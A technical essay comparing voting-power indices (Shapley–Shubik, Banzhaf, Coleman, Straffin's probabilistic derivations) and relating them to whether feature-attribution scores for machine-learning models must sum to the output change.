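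### Unanimity, majority and a fixed prize

The Shapley–Shubik index thus gives a committee member the same score under both rules, although the member decides the outcome twice as often under majority rule. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, take this as a sign that the index misses something. Intuitively, a committee member has less power in absolute terms under unanimity, or at least a different amount. An index with a fixed total measures only each member's share, which is $1/n$ under any rule that gives all $n$ members equal rights.

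The gap grows with the size of the committee. In *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, Machover compares two committees of seven. Under unanimity, a member has a swing only when the other six all vote yes, which happens in one case in 64. Under majority rule, a member has a swing whenever the other six split three to three, which happens in 20 cases in 64, or 5/16. Each member's share of the total is 1/7 in both committees. He likens the committees to two populations with the same distribution of relative wealth, one of which is much richer than the other.

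A voter doesn't always want more influence. Machover adds that a voter who expects to disagree with the rest of the committee would prefer unanimity, because it guarantees them a veto.

Felsenthal and Machover trace the disagreement to two notions of power, which they and William Zwicker named in a 1998 paper. I-power is a voter's influence over whether a motion passes. P-power is a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winning side divides among its members.

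Total P-power is fixed because the prize is fixed. If three interchangeable parties divide a pot of money, each can expect a third of it, whether the deal needs all three of them or only two. The Shapley–Shubik index therefore measures P-power correctly when it assigns each party one third under both unanimity and majority rule. I-power involves no prize to divide, and the total amount of influence depends on the voting rule.

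P-power is close to attribution, and I-power to influence, in the senses used in earlier sections. In attribution, the output change takes the place of the fixed prize.

Felsenthal and Machover also argue that a fixed prize is a poor model of most votes. A new law affects its opponents as well as its supporters, and its benefits need not add up to a constant. With a secret ballot, nobody would know who was entitled to a share. These objections do not apply to features, which do not bargain or benefit from the outcome. The point about swings still applies, because a prediction can depend on several features at once, each of which could overturn it alone.

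### From Penrose to Coleman

The idea of power as influence came first. In 1946 Lionel Penrose defined a voter's power as the amount by which the chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half when everyone else votes at random. He noted that this is half the probability of having a swing. In the committee of three, a member is on the winning side in five of the eight divisions under unanimity, counting those in which the member votes no and the motion fails, and in six under majority rule. These chances exceed one half by 1/8 and 1/4, which is half the Banzhaf value in each case. Penrose doubled his measure in 1952 and so arrived at the Banzhaf value 13 years before John Banzhaf's first paper.

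Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published their index in 1954 as an application of the Shapley value, and researchers came to regard the study of voting power as a branch of cooperative game theory, in which players divide a payoff. Shapley later wrote that in voting "the acquisition of power is the payoff".

Shapley and Shubik claimed that any scheme for assigning power either yields their index or leads to logical inconsistency. Felsenthal and Machover point out that this is false. The uniqueness proof behind the claim relies on adding games, but the sum of two voting games is not a voting game, because a coalition that wins in both would be worth 2.

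Banzhaf, a lawyer, reinvented the measure of influence in 1965, during American disputes over whether every citizen's vote counted equally. He objected that Shapley and Shubik's theory treats legislators as players trying to maximise their winnings. James Coleman developed the objection more fully in 1971. He argued that the question is usually whether a group will take a certain action, not how the winners will divide the spoils, and that the action's consequences cannot be split up at will.

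Coleman proposed separate measures of the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it. The first is the probability that a member has a swing, given that the motion passes. The second is the probability that a member has a swing, given that the motion fails. For the committee of three, these measures distinguish the two powers, while the single Shapley-Shubik figure does not.

| Score of each member | Unanimity | Majority |
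|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik index | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Power to prevent action | 1 | 1/2 |
| Power to initiate action | 1/7 | 1/2 |
| Any of the last three, rescaled to sum to 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Under a unanimity rule, each member has complete power to block a motion but very little power to get one passed. Rescaling members' scores so that they sum to one removes this difference, and Felsenthal and Machover think this is partly why other researchers took Coleman's measures for mere copies of Banzhaf's.

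Felsenthal and Machover mainly criticize the field for treating influence as if it were money, something people can add up and share out. They cite, for example, a 1978 exchange in which Michael Laver objected to a version of the Banzhaf index that gave a full point to every party able to bring down a winning coalition. He argued that if three parties could each do so, they should split the profits. R. J. Johnston accepted the objection and devised an index that divides a single point among them. If three members must decide unanimously, his index gives each a third of a point for the coalition of all three, although each could defeat a motion alone. Felsenthal and Machover conclude that Johnston's correction makes sense only for dividing a prize, and that it spoiled a good index of influence.

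Two years later Brian Barry attacked the assumption that the power in a committee sums to one. He thought the Banzhaf index shared this assumption, and dismissed it as "a mere gimmick". He then proposed his own measure, which in the basic case of independent random votes is exactly half the Banzhaf value.

### Whether each index fits only one notion

Turnovec, Mercik and Mazurkiewicz, in *I-Power and P-Power*, deny that the Shapley–Shubik index is tied to prizes. They rank members by strength of support for a motion and treat all rankings as equally likely. If a member votes yes, so does everyone who supports the motion more strongly. The pivot's vote therefore always matches the outcome, and the index is the probability of being the pivot, which doesn't involve dividing a prize.

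They also rescale the Banzhaf index so that its scores sum to the worth of the full coalition, which turns it into a rule for dividing a prize. They conclude that both indices can measure both notions, and that it is a mistake to reject either index because of its origin.

An index's origin does not settle what it measures. Felsenthal and Machover acknowledge that Philip Straffin derived the Shapley–Shubik index from a model of influence in 1977, though they object that his voters behave like clones of one another. But the difficulty with unanimity and majority remains. Even as a probability of being the pivot, the index sums to 1 and gives each of three members 1/3 under both rules. The derivation does show that a measure of influence can have a fixed total if it counts something that exactly one voter has at a time.

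For Turnovec and colleagues, the most plausible interpretation of the total of the Banzhaf values is the average number of swings per division. This average is 1 for a committee with a dictator and $n/2^{n-1}$ for a committee of $n$ members who all have a veto. It also depends on how the votes are distributed. If a motion needs 51 votes out of 100, the total is 10/8 for three members with 50, 30 and 20 votes, but 12/8 if they have 45, 30 and 25.

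They are reluctant to call this number the power of the committee. A committee has the authority to decide under any voting rule, so one could equally say that its power is constant. In their view, nobody knows what the power of a committee is, which is a problem for anyone who wants to divide that power among the members. If the scores are probabilities of having a swing, each has a clear meaning without the total.

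### What replaces efficiency

Linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom are not enough to single out the Banzhaf value, so its axiom systems need something in place of efficiency. One candidate is the total power axiom, a version of which Pradeep Dubey and Shapley used in 1979. It sets the sum of the scores at

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

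which is 3/4 for AND and 3/2 for majority. Mathematically this does the same work as efficiency, because it fixes the total. As a justification it is weak. The right-hand side is simply the Banzhaf formula added up over the players, so only someone who already wanted to weight all coalitions equally would accept it.

The other candidate, 2-efficiency, is more appealing in itself. It requires a merged pair of players to score the sum of their separate scores, as in the generalised version that Patel and colleagues use. If two members of a three-member committee that decides by majority merge, they can pass or block any motion by themselves. The merged voter's Banzhaf value is 1, which is the sum of the two members' earlier values of 1/2 each. Its Shapley–Shubik index is also 1, but the two members' indices added up to only 2/3 before the merger.

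A short proof shows how 2-efficiency leads to the Banzhaf value. It uses linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom in the form that gives a player who adds the same amount to every coalition exactly that amount. Take an AND of $t$ players, in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains all $t$ of them. By symmetry, they all receive the same score, $a_t$. Merging two of them leaves an AND of $t-1$ players, so 2-efficiency requires $a_{t-1} = 2a_t$. With only one player in the AND, that player adds 1 to every coalition, so $a_1 = 1$. Therefore

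$$a_t = \frac{1}{2^{t-1}}, \qquad \text{whereas efficiency would require} \qquad a_t = \frac{1}{t}.$$

Every game is a weighted sum of ANDs, with the dividends as weights, so by linearity the scores for ANDs determine the scores for all other games. For majority, the first voter's score is $1/2 + 1/2 - 2/4 = 1/2$, whereas the same sum with the efficient scores gives 1/3.

*Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices revisited* (2001) characterises both indices for voting games, using axiom systems that differ in only one axiom. These axioms leave open the zero point and the unit of scale, which simple normalising axioms then fix.

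### Values without efficiency

In *Value Theory Without Efficiency* (1981), Dubey, Abraham Neyman and Robert Weber dropped efficiency without requiring the scores to sum to another total. They kept four conditions. A value must be linear and treat players symmetrically. It must not give any player a negative score in a game where joining a coalition never lowers the coalition's worth. In an additive game, where each player adds a fixed amount to any coalition, it must give each player that amount.

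The values that meet these conditions are the semivalues,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} p_{|S|}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr], \qquad \sum_{s=0}^{d-1} \binom{d-1}{s} p_s = 1,$$

where the weights $p_s$ depend only on the size of the coalition and are never negative. The condition on additive games fixes the scale, much as linear agreement does for the influence measure of Leino and colleagues. Neither condition mentions a total for games in which the players interact.

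With three players there are three weights, and they must satisfy $p_0 + 2p_1 + p_2 = 1$. Each player scores $p_2$ for AND and $2p_1$ for majority.

| Semivalue | $p_0$ | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Score for AND | Score for majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Occlusion-1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue. For three players, the AND and majority games are enough to prove this. Efficiency requires $3p_2 = 1$ for AND and $6p_1 = 1$ for majority, so $p_2 = 1/3$ and $p_1 = 1/6$. Since the weights must satisfy $p_0 + 2p_1 + p_2 = 1$, $p_0$ is also $1/3$.

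Dubey, Neyman and Weber also describe the semivalues that apply consistently to games of any size. Each is a player's average marginal contribution when every other player joins independently with probability $t$, where $t$ is drawn from some distribution. The Banzhaf value always uses $t = 1/2$, Occlusion-1 always uses $t = 1$, and the Shapley value draws $t$ uniformly from 0 to 1. Someone who gives up efficiency needs another reason for choosing this distribution, just as a user of distributional influence must choose the distribution of interest.

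### Rescaling the Banzhaf value

Dividing each Banzhaf value by the total gives the normalised Banzhaf index, which sums to 1. Within one voting game, this preserves the ranking of the voters and the ratios between their scores, but it changes the absolute level of the scores, so comparisons between games can mislead. Dubey and Shapley warned in 1979 that this normalisation is "not as innocent as it seems".

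Normalising the Banzhaf values makes AND and majority indistinguishable, as in the table of committee scores. The normalised index can also move in the wrong direction, falling when a member has a swing more often. Felsenthal and Machover describe a committee that needs three votes to pass a motion, in which three members have one vote each and a fourth has none. Each member with a vote has a Banzhaf value of 1/4 and a normalised index of 1/3. If the fourth member also gets a vote and the threshold stays at three, the first member's Banzhaf value rises to 3/8 but the normalised index falls to 1/4, because the total of all members' Banzhaf values doubles while the first member's value rises by only half.

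Turnovec and colleagues give an example in which a member's normalised Banzhaf index rises when it stops using one of its votes. A motion needs nine votes, and the members have 6, 4, 1, 1 and 1. If the largest member never uses one of its six votes, its Banzhaf value falls from 9/16 to 8/16, but its normalised index rises from 9/19 to 1/2. The Shapley–Shubik index also sums to one, yet it falls from 0.55 to 0.5, so a fixed total is not enough to cause the anomaly. The anomaly arises because the normalised index divides by the sum of all members' Banzhaf values, which also changes.

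This kind of result misled Felsenthal and Machover for several years. In 1995 they noticed that a voter could take over another's votes and lose normalised power, and they concluded that only the Shapley–Shubik index was reasonable. In a later example, a motion needs 11 votes and the members have 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. When the largest member takes over one of the single votes, its normalised Banzhaf index falls from 11/23 to 17/36, but its unnormalised Banzhaf value rises from 33/64 to 17/32, so it has gained influence.

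Rescaling works even less well for feature scores, which can be negative. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to power indices for explaining AI systems, considers a game with three features. A coalition is worth 0 if it is empty, full or contains only the first feature, and 1 otherwise. The Banzhaf values are −1/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The output change is 0, so rescaling the values to sum to it would multiply all three by 0. If the scores had a negative total and the output change were positive, rescaling would reverse every sign.

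### Sufficient sets as winning coalitions

*From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and colleagues, 2024) treats a classifier's features as voters. A set of features wins if it is sufficient for the prediction, meaning that when those features are fixed at their values in the input, the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take. A feature is critical to a winning set if removing it makes the set insufficient.

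Suppose AND and majority take binary features. At the input $(1,1,1)$, the only sufficient set for AND contains all three features, while any two are sufficient for majority. These are the unanimity and majority games from before, with the same swings. The game can change with the prediction. At the input $(0,0,0)$, fixing any single feature guarantees that AND outputs 0, so a feature is critical only when it is the only one fixed.

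Létoffé and colleagues argue that SHAP can rank features misleadingly because it measures changes in the expected output and ignores whether a feature is critical. In support, they quote Shapley and Shubik's 1954 definition, in which a member's power depends on "the chance he has of being critical to the success of a winning ...". That definition is about deciding outcomes rather than sharing a prize, so it favours Turnovec and colleagues' reading of the index.

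In this game, even an efficient score does not satisfy completeness as machine-learning researchers define it. If the classifier gives more than one answer, the full set of features wins and the empty set loses, so efficient scores sum to 1. Recoding the classes from 0 and 1 to 0 and 100 would multiply the output change by 100, but the scores would still sum to 1.

A drawback of this approach is that all insufficient sets are worth 0, although some come much closer to guaranteeing the prediction than others. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, therefore give these sets partial credit. They find minimal sets of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction, and count each set's adversarial examples, the inputs that result from such changes. Fixing any one feature in a minimal set rules out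 all of that set's adversarial examples. A coalition's worth is the number of adversarial examples it rules out, divided by the number of minimal sets.

If there are $n$ minimal sets, and one of them has $k$ features and $w$ adversarial examples, each of its features receives

$$\frac{w}{n k} \ \text{ from the Shapley version}, \qquad \frac{w}{n\,2^{k-1}} \ \text{ from the Banzhaf version}.$$

The divisors $k$ and $2^{k-1}$ are the same as for an AND of $k$ players. In the paper's main example, the feature set {1, 2} has one adversarial example, {1, 3} has four, and {2, 3} has two. Because each set has two features, both versions give features 1, 2 and 3 the scores 5/6, 1/2 and 1, which sum to 7/3, the worth of the full coalition. The versions differ when a set has at least three features. For a single set of three features with 12 adversarial examples, the Shapley version gives each feature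 4, for a total of 12, while the Banzhaf version gives each feature 3, for a total of 9.

Since the Banzhaf version is not efficient, Huang and colleagues relax the axiom to $\gamma$-efficiency, which requires the scores to sum to a number $\gamma$ that can vary from one explanation to the next. As stated, this condition excludes nothing, because every list of scores has some sum. Their formula for $\gamma$ is more useful, since users can calculate what sum to expect. In both versions, unlike in SHAP, a feature's score is non-zero exactly when the feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set. This property does not depend on efficiency, and in most of their tests the two versions ranked the top features almost identically.

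### Choosing an index by the question

Naudot and colleagues compare several indices axiom by axiom and conclude that none is best for every purpose. For single features, they consider the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value, Occlusion-1 (which they call the counterfactual index) and the Owen value. The Owen value is an efficient variant of the Shapley value for features in known groups. It divides the total among the groups, then divides each group's share among its members.

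An efficient index can still give very different scores when the features are grouped differently. Suppose the second and third features of majority form a group and the first stands alone. The group can secure the outcome by itself, so the Owen value gives 0 to the first feature and 1/2 to each of the others. These scores sum to 1, but features with identical roles in the model receive different scores.

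The guide recommends Occlusion-1 for decisions about individual features. It is the only one of the four indices whose scores always equal the effect of removing one feature from the full set. The guide suggests the Shapley or Banzhaf value for a broader view of how features contribute in different combinations. It also advises users to check whether another index would change the ranking, since a change would mean that the indices measure different things.

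Naudot and colleagues also discuss indices that score the number of features present instead of the features themselves. The Shapley version scores each coalition size by the average gain in worth from the previous size to that one. For sizes one, two and three, its scores are $(0,0,1)$ for AND and $(0,1,0)$ for majority. Both lists sum to 1, but they differ because AND needs three features and majority needs only two. The Banzhaf version gives $(0,0,3/4)$ and $(0,3/2,0)$, with the whole total in each case on the size at which the outcome changes. An efficient index can therefore distinguish the two functions, but only if it does not score individual features.

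## How dependence between inputs decides whether influences sum to the output change

Leino and colleagues relied on a result by Philip Straffin when they cited power indices against completeness. Straffin derived both the Banzhaf value and the Shapley–Shubik index as the probability that a voter's choice decides the outcome. The derivations differ only in whether voters have separate probabilities of voting yes or share a single one. He published the result in *Homogeneity, Independence, and Power Indices* (1977), but Leino and colleagues cite his later chapter, *The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf Power Indices as Probabilities* (1988). Neither derivation assumes that the scores have a fixed total, so comparing them shows what produces one.

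### Coalitions that form at random

Straffin's result builds on the multilinear extension, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1972. Suppose that each player $j$ joins a coalition with probability $p_j$, independently of the others. The multilinear extension is the expected worth of the resulting coalition:

$$F(p) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} v(S) \prod_{j \in S} p_j \prod_{j \notin S} (1 - p_j).$$

If every probability is 0 or 1, only one coalition can form, and $F$ equals that coalition's worth. For three-input AND, $F$ is $p_1p_2p_3$. For three-input majority, it is $p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3$. These are the formulas of the two models with probabilities in place of feature values.

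Most models differ from their multilinear extensions. Take $f = x_1^2 x_2$ with the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,1)$. If each feature can only be on or off, $f$ matches two-input AND, so its extension is $p_1p_2$. At $(1/2, 1/2)$ the extension is 1/4, but the model's output is 1/8. Integrated gradients gives the features 2/3 and 1/3, while the Shapley value gives each 1/2. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the two methods agree for a function only if it is the sum of a multilinear function and one-variable functions.

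The partial derivative of the extension is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial p_i} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \Bigl[\prod_{j \in S} p_j \prod_{j \notin S,\, j \neq i} (1 - p_j)\Bigr]\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

which is player $i$'s expected marginal contribution. In a voting game, it is the chance that voter $i$ has a swing. For the first voter, this chance is $p_2p_3$ under unanimity and $p_2(1-p_3) + p_3(1-p_2)$ under majority rule.

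### Separate and shared probabilities

A voter's probability of voting yes changes from one motion to the next, so an index has to average over the possible probabilities. Leech (1989), in *Power Indices and Probabilistic Voting Assumptions*, describes Straffin's two ways of averaging. Under the independence assumption, each voter draws a separate probability from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Under the homogeneity assumption, all voters share a single probability $t$ drawn from that distribution. Leech interprets the shared probability as a common set of values that all voters use to judge a motion.

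With separate draws, the average of $p_2p_3$ is $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$, and the average for majority rule is $1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2$. These are the Banzhaf values. With a shared probability, the averages are

$$\int_0^1 t^2\, dt = \frac{1}{3} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \int_0^1 2t(1-t)\, dt = \frac{1}{3},$$

which are the Shapley–Shubik indices.

Once the voters know $t$, they vote independently. But to an observer who does not know $t$, their votes are correlated, because a yes from one voter suggests that $t$ is high. Ruff and Pukelsheim (2010), in *A Probabilistic Synopsis of Binary Decision Rules*, calculate that any two votes have a correlation of 1/3, whatever the size of the committee, and point out that every number of yes votes, from none to all, is equally likely. A committee of three is therefore unanimous, for or against, half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if the votes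 were independent.

This explains why the Shapley–Shubik index is the same under unanimity and majority rule. The number of yes votes among the other two voters is equally likely to be zero, one or two. A swing requires both to vote yes under unanimity and exactly one to vote yes under majority rule, and each case has probability 1/3.

Leech shows that the Banzhaf value needs a weaker assumption than Straffin's. The formula for a voter's chance of a swing is linear in each of the other voters' probabilities of voting yes. If those probabilities are drawn independently, only their means matter, and the result is the Banzhaf value whenever every mean is 1/2. The Banzhaf value therefore still applies when some voters have much firmer opinions than others. For example, one committee member could have a probability of exactly 1/2 for every motion, while another is certain to vote yes on half the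 motions and no on the rest.

Leech says that the shared probability $t$ must be uniformly distributed to give the Shapley–Shubik index. This is true if the derivation has to work for committees of every size. For three voters, though, the chance of a swing involves only $t$ and $t^2$, so any distribution with a mean of 1/2 and a mean square of 1/3 gives the same index. For example, $t$ could be about 0.211 or 0.789 with equal probability.

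### Adding up the chances of a swing

Let $h(t)$ be the multilinear extension when every player joins with the same probability $t$. By the chain rule, its derivative $h'(t)$ is the sum of the players' expected marginal contributions at that probability.

Owen proved that the Shapley value is the average of the partial derivative of $F$ as the shared probability goes from 0 to 1. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses his formula to compute exact Shapley values. The Banzhaf value is the partial derivative at the midpoint, where every probability is 1/2, as *Energy-Based Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) notes. The totals are therefore

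$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = \int_0^1 h'(t)\, dt = h(1) - h(0) = v(N) - v(\varnothing), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{d} \beta_i = h'\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The first equation applies the completeness proof for integrated gradients to the multilinear extension. It uses the slope of $h$ at every value of $t$, whereas the Banzhaf total uses the slope at only one value of $t$.

For AND, $h(t) = t^3$ and $h'(t) = 3t^2$. For majority, $h(t) = 3t^2 - 2t^3$ and $h'(t) = 6t - 6t^2$. Both curves rise from 0 to 1, so both have an average slope of 1. The AND curve rises mostly near $t = 1$, so its slope at the midpoint is only 3/4. The majority curve is steepest at the midpoint, where its slope is 3/2. The Occlusion-1 totals, 3 for AND and 0 for majority, are the slopes at $t = 1$.

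Ruff and Pukelsheim prove that, for $n$ voters, the Banzhaf total of every voting rule lies between the total for unanimity, $n/2^{n-1}$, and the total for majority rule, which is close to $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ when $n$ is large. With 101 voters, the total can range from almost zero to about 8, whereas the Shapley–Shubik total is still 1.

### The amount of dependence

Dependence between votes is not enough to give a total of 1. Suppose that three voters share a probability $t$ with a mean of 1/2, but that its distribution need not be uniform. The correlation $\rho$ between any two votes is then four times the variance of $t$, so the mean of $t^2$ is $(1+\rho)/4$. Putting this into $h'(t)$ gives the average totals

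$$\text{AND: } \frac{3(1+\rho)}{4}, \qquad \text{majority: } \frac{3(1-\rho)}{2}.$$

| Correlation between two votes | Total for AND | Total for majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0, as for the Banzhaf value | 3/4 | 3/2 |
| 1/5 | 9/10 | 6/5 |
| 1/3, as for the Shapley–Shubik index | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3/2 | 0 |

The totals move towards 1 as the correlation rises to 1/3, then move away again. If everyone always votes the same way, nobody has a swing under majority rule. Under unanimity, all three voters have one whenever they vote yes, which is half the time. In larger committees, a correlation of 1/3 is not enough to guarantee totals of 1, because the totals also depend on higher powers of $t$.

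### Clones, parties and real elections

Felsenthal and Machover object to Straffin's assumption that voters share the same probability of voting yes. They want an index of a priori power, which depends only on the voting rule. The assumption is a substantial claim about how people behave, so in their view the resulting index is not a priori.

Steffen (2002), in *Essays in the Theory of Voting Power*, replies that independence is also a claim about behaviour, and that someone who knows nothing about the voters has no more reason to assume their votes are unrelated than to assume they are correlated. An example with three voters supports him. If all eight ways they can vote are equally likely, their votes are independent. If instead each number of yes votes is equally likely, and every group of that size is equally likely to cast them, the result is Straffin's shared probability, under which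 the votes are correlated. Both assumptions treat the possibilities impartially, but they give different indices.

Steffen also discusses partial homogeneity, in which some voters share a probability and others don't. In his example from German politics, the Social Democrats support a motion with probability $t$, the Christian Democrats with probability $1-t$, and the Free Democrats, who stand between them, with probability 1/2. Suppose any two parties form a majority and $t$ is uniform. The chances of a swing are as follows.

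| Party | Unanimity | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Christian Democrats | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Free Democrats | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Total | 2/3 | 5/3 |

The votes of the two large parties now have a correlation of −1/3, and both totals are further from 1 than they would be with independent votes. Under majority rule, the centre party gains influence because it decides the outcome whenever the other two disagree. Under unanimity, it loses influence because the other two rarely both vote yes.

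Felsenthal and Machover's objection does not carry over directly to features. Integrated gradients averages gradients over inputs at which every feature has moved the same fraction of the way from the baseline to the input. This choice of inputs does not imply that the features resemble one another or tend to change together, but a user can still ask why the average should cover only those inputs.

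For voters, one can check which assumption is closer to the truth. A voter's chance of deciding a majority vote among $n$ people is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$ if votes are independent and fair, and $1/n$ under Straffin's shared probability. In 2004, Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi compared such predictions with data from American and European elections. They found that the chance of casting a decisive vote was roughly proportional to $1/n$, and concluded that the usual indices exaggerate the power of voters in large electorates.

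This is good evidence against independent, fair votes, but not evidence that the total influence is 1. If the shared probability has a smooth density $g$, the chance of a decisive vote in a large electorate is about $g(1/2)/n$, which is also proportional to $1/n$, and the voters' chances sum to about $g(1/2)$. A uniform density gives a total of 1, but a density of $6t(1-t)$, which makes close elections more common, gives 1.5. Felsenthal and Machover could also reply that an a priori index is not meant to predict how people vote.

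### Other ways for a vote to matter

A vote can matter without being a swing. In *The Roll Call Interpretation of the Shapley Value*, Kurz and Napel (2018) consider voters who vote one after another in a random order. The pivot is the voter whose vote settles the outcome, by making the motion certain to pass or certain to fail. Under majority rule in a committee of three, the second voter is the pivot if the first two agree; otherwise the third is.

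Every roll call has exactly one pivot, so the voters' chances of being the pivot sum to 1 whatever the distribution of their votes. Suppose a three-member committee requires unanimity, and one member always votes no while the other two always vote yes. The member who votes no is the pivot in every order, so the scores are $(1,0,0)$. Kurz and Napel extend this to all cooperative games by giving a player who refuses to join credit for the worth that the refusal makes unattainable. The scores then sum to the worth of the full coalition.

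These scores equal the Shapley value in every game exactly when the votes are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of any particular group voting yes depends only on the group's size. Independent, fair votes are exchangeable, so they give the Banzhaf value when we count swings and the Shapley–Shubik index when we count pivots. Independence alone therefore doesn't determine which index is appropriate.

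When votes depend on one another, they also carry information. In *The Prediction Value* (2013), Kurz, Napel and two co-authors score a voter by how much learning that person's vote changes the expected outcome:

$$\xi_i = E\bigl[v(S) \mid i \in S\bigr] - E\bigl[v(S) \mid i \notin S\bigr],$$

where $S$ is the group that votes yes. If the votes are independent, this is the expected marginal contribution, and if they are also fair, it is the Banzhaf value. If the votes are correlated, even someone whose vote doesn't count can have a positive score, because their vote helps to predict the others.

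In Straffin's model, the members of a three-person committee all vote yes with the same probability, which is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Under unanimity, the motion passes half the time when the first voter says yes and never when the first voter says no, so that voter's prediction value is 1/2. Under majority rule, it passes with probability 5/6 after a yes and 1/6 after a no, so the prediction value is 2/3. The three voters' prediction values therefore sum to 3/2 under unanimity and 2 under majority rule, while their swing probabilities, calculated from the same distribution of votes, sum to 1 under both rules. Whether the scores have a fixed total thus depends on both what they measure and how the votes depend on one another.

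### Correlated features and missing features

Straffin's probabilities describe how votes vary while someone computes the index. For features, they correspond to how an explanation method switches features on and off, which need not follow any pattern in the data. His result therefore does not imply that the Shapley value suits datasets with correlated features and the Banzhaf value suits datasets with independent ones, though a reader of Leino and colleagues might draw that conclusion.

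When the game sets absent features to their baseline values, the data do not enter the calculation at all. They do enter if the method replaces absent features with random values, which researchers do in two main ways. The marginal treatment draws the missing features from the data without regard to the known ones, and the conditional treatment draws them given the known ones:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

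Here $x_S$ contains the known features, $\bar S$ is the set of missing ones, and $X$ is a random input from the data. Both treatments give $f(x)$ when all features are known and the average output $E[f(X)]$ when none are. The Shapley values therefore sum to $f(x) - E[f(X)]$ under either treatment, however the features are correlated.

The choice between the marginal and conditional treatments can still change the individual scores. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a second feature $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. For the input $(1,1)$, the marginal treatment gives Shapley values of $(1/2, 0)$. The conditional treatment gives $(1/4, 1/4)$, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. Both pairs sum to 1/2, but only the marginal treatment gives the unused feature a score of zero.

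The next table shows both values for three-input AND at the input $(1,1,1)$ on two datasets. In the first, the features are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the second, each feature is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but all three always have the same value.

| Features in the data | Treatment of missing features | $f(x) - E[f(X)]$ | Shapley total | Banzhaf total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
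| Independent | Marginal or conditional | 7/8 | 7/8 | 27/32 |
| Identical | Marginal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Identical | Conditional | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/8 |

For both datasets, the Shapley values are complete and the Banzhaf values are not. Changing how dependent the features are in the data changes the amount to be explained, but not which values are complete.

Straffin's result nevertheless helps Leino and colleagues more than their own use of it, which is to cite the Banzhaf value as an attribution measure that lacks completeness. In Straffin's derivation, however, both indices are measures of influence, because each gives a voter's probability of having a swing. The scores sum to 1 under one distribution of the voters' probabilities, without anyone requiring it, and generally do not under others. This is a good reason to doubt that every measure of influence must be complete, but it has little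 bearing on attribution, where the purpose is to divide a known total.

### The only distribution that gives completeness

Straffin's two assumptions correspond to two choices of the distribution of interest, $P$, in Leino and colleagues' measure. For AND and majority, averaging the gradient over the diagonal from $(0,0,0)$ to $(1,1,1)$ gives the Shapley values, and averaging it over the whole cube gives the Banzhaf values. *Faith-Shap* (2022) describes the same contrast for the scores of feature groups, using higher derivatives instead of the gradient. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) proves that a group's Shapley score is the integral, over $p$ from 0 to 1, of its weighted Banzhaf score with joining probability $p$.

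Completeness for single features does not extend to these group scores. In AND, a pair's score is the average probability that the third feature is on, which is 1/2 along the diagonal. The scores of the three pairs therefore sum to 3/2, in addition to the total of 1 for the single features.

Could a user choose some other $P$ and still have influences that add up? Multiply each influence by the change in its feature, as before, and write $\Delta = x - x'$ for the list of changes. Completeness then requires

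$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \Delta_i \int \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(z)\, P(z)\, dz = f(x) - f(x').$$

The uniform distribution on the segment from baseline to input satisfies this equation for every smooth $f$, because it gives integrated gradients. It is the only distribution that does so if the input differs from the baseline. The following proof is not from the papers above.

Let $U$ be the uniform distribution on the segment, and suppose that $P$ also satisfies the equation for every smooth $f$. Let $\mu = P - U$ be the difference between the two distributions, which may assign negative weight to some regions. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

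$$\int \sum_{i=1}^{d} \Delta_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(z)\, d\mu(z) = 0.$$

Now take any smooth function $f$ that is zero outside some bounded region, and shift it along the direction of $\Delta$:

$$m(s) = \int f(z + s\Delta)\, d\mu(z).$$

The shifted function is also smooth, so the previous equation applies to it and gives $m'(s) = 0$. Therefore $m(s)$ is constant. For very large $s$, the shifted function is non-zero only in a distant region where $\mu$ has almost no weight, so $m(s)$ approaches 0. Since $m$ is constant, $m(0) = 0$. Every such function therefore has the same average under $P$ and $U$, which is possible only if $P$ and $U$ are the same distribution.

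Requiring completeness for all smooth models thus fixes $P$. $P$ cannot then be the distribution of real inputs, unless those inputs lie evenly along the segment. For this form of score, completeness conflicts with distributional faithfulness, the requirement that scores depend only on the model's behaviour on relevant inputs.

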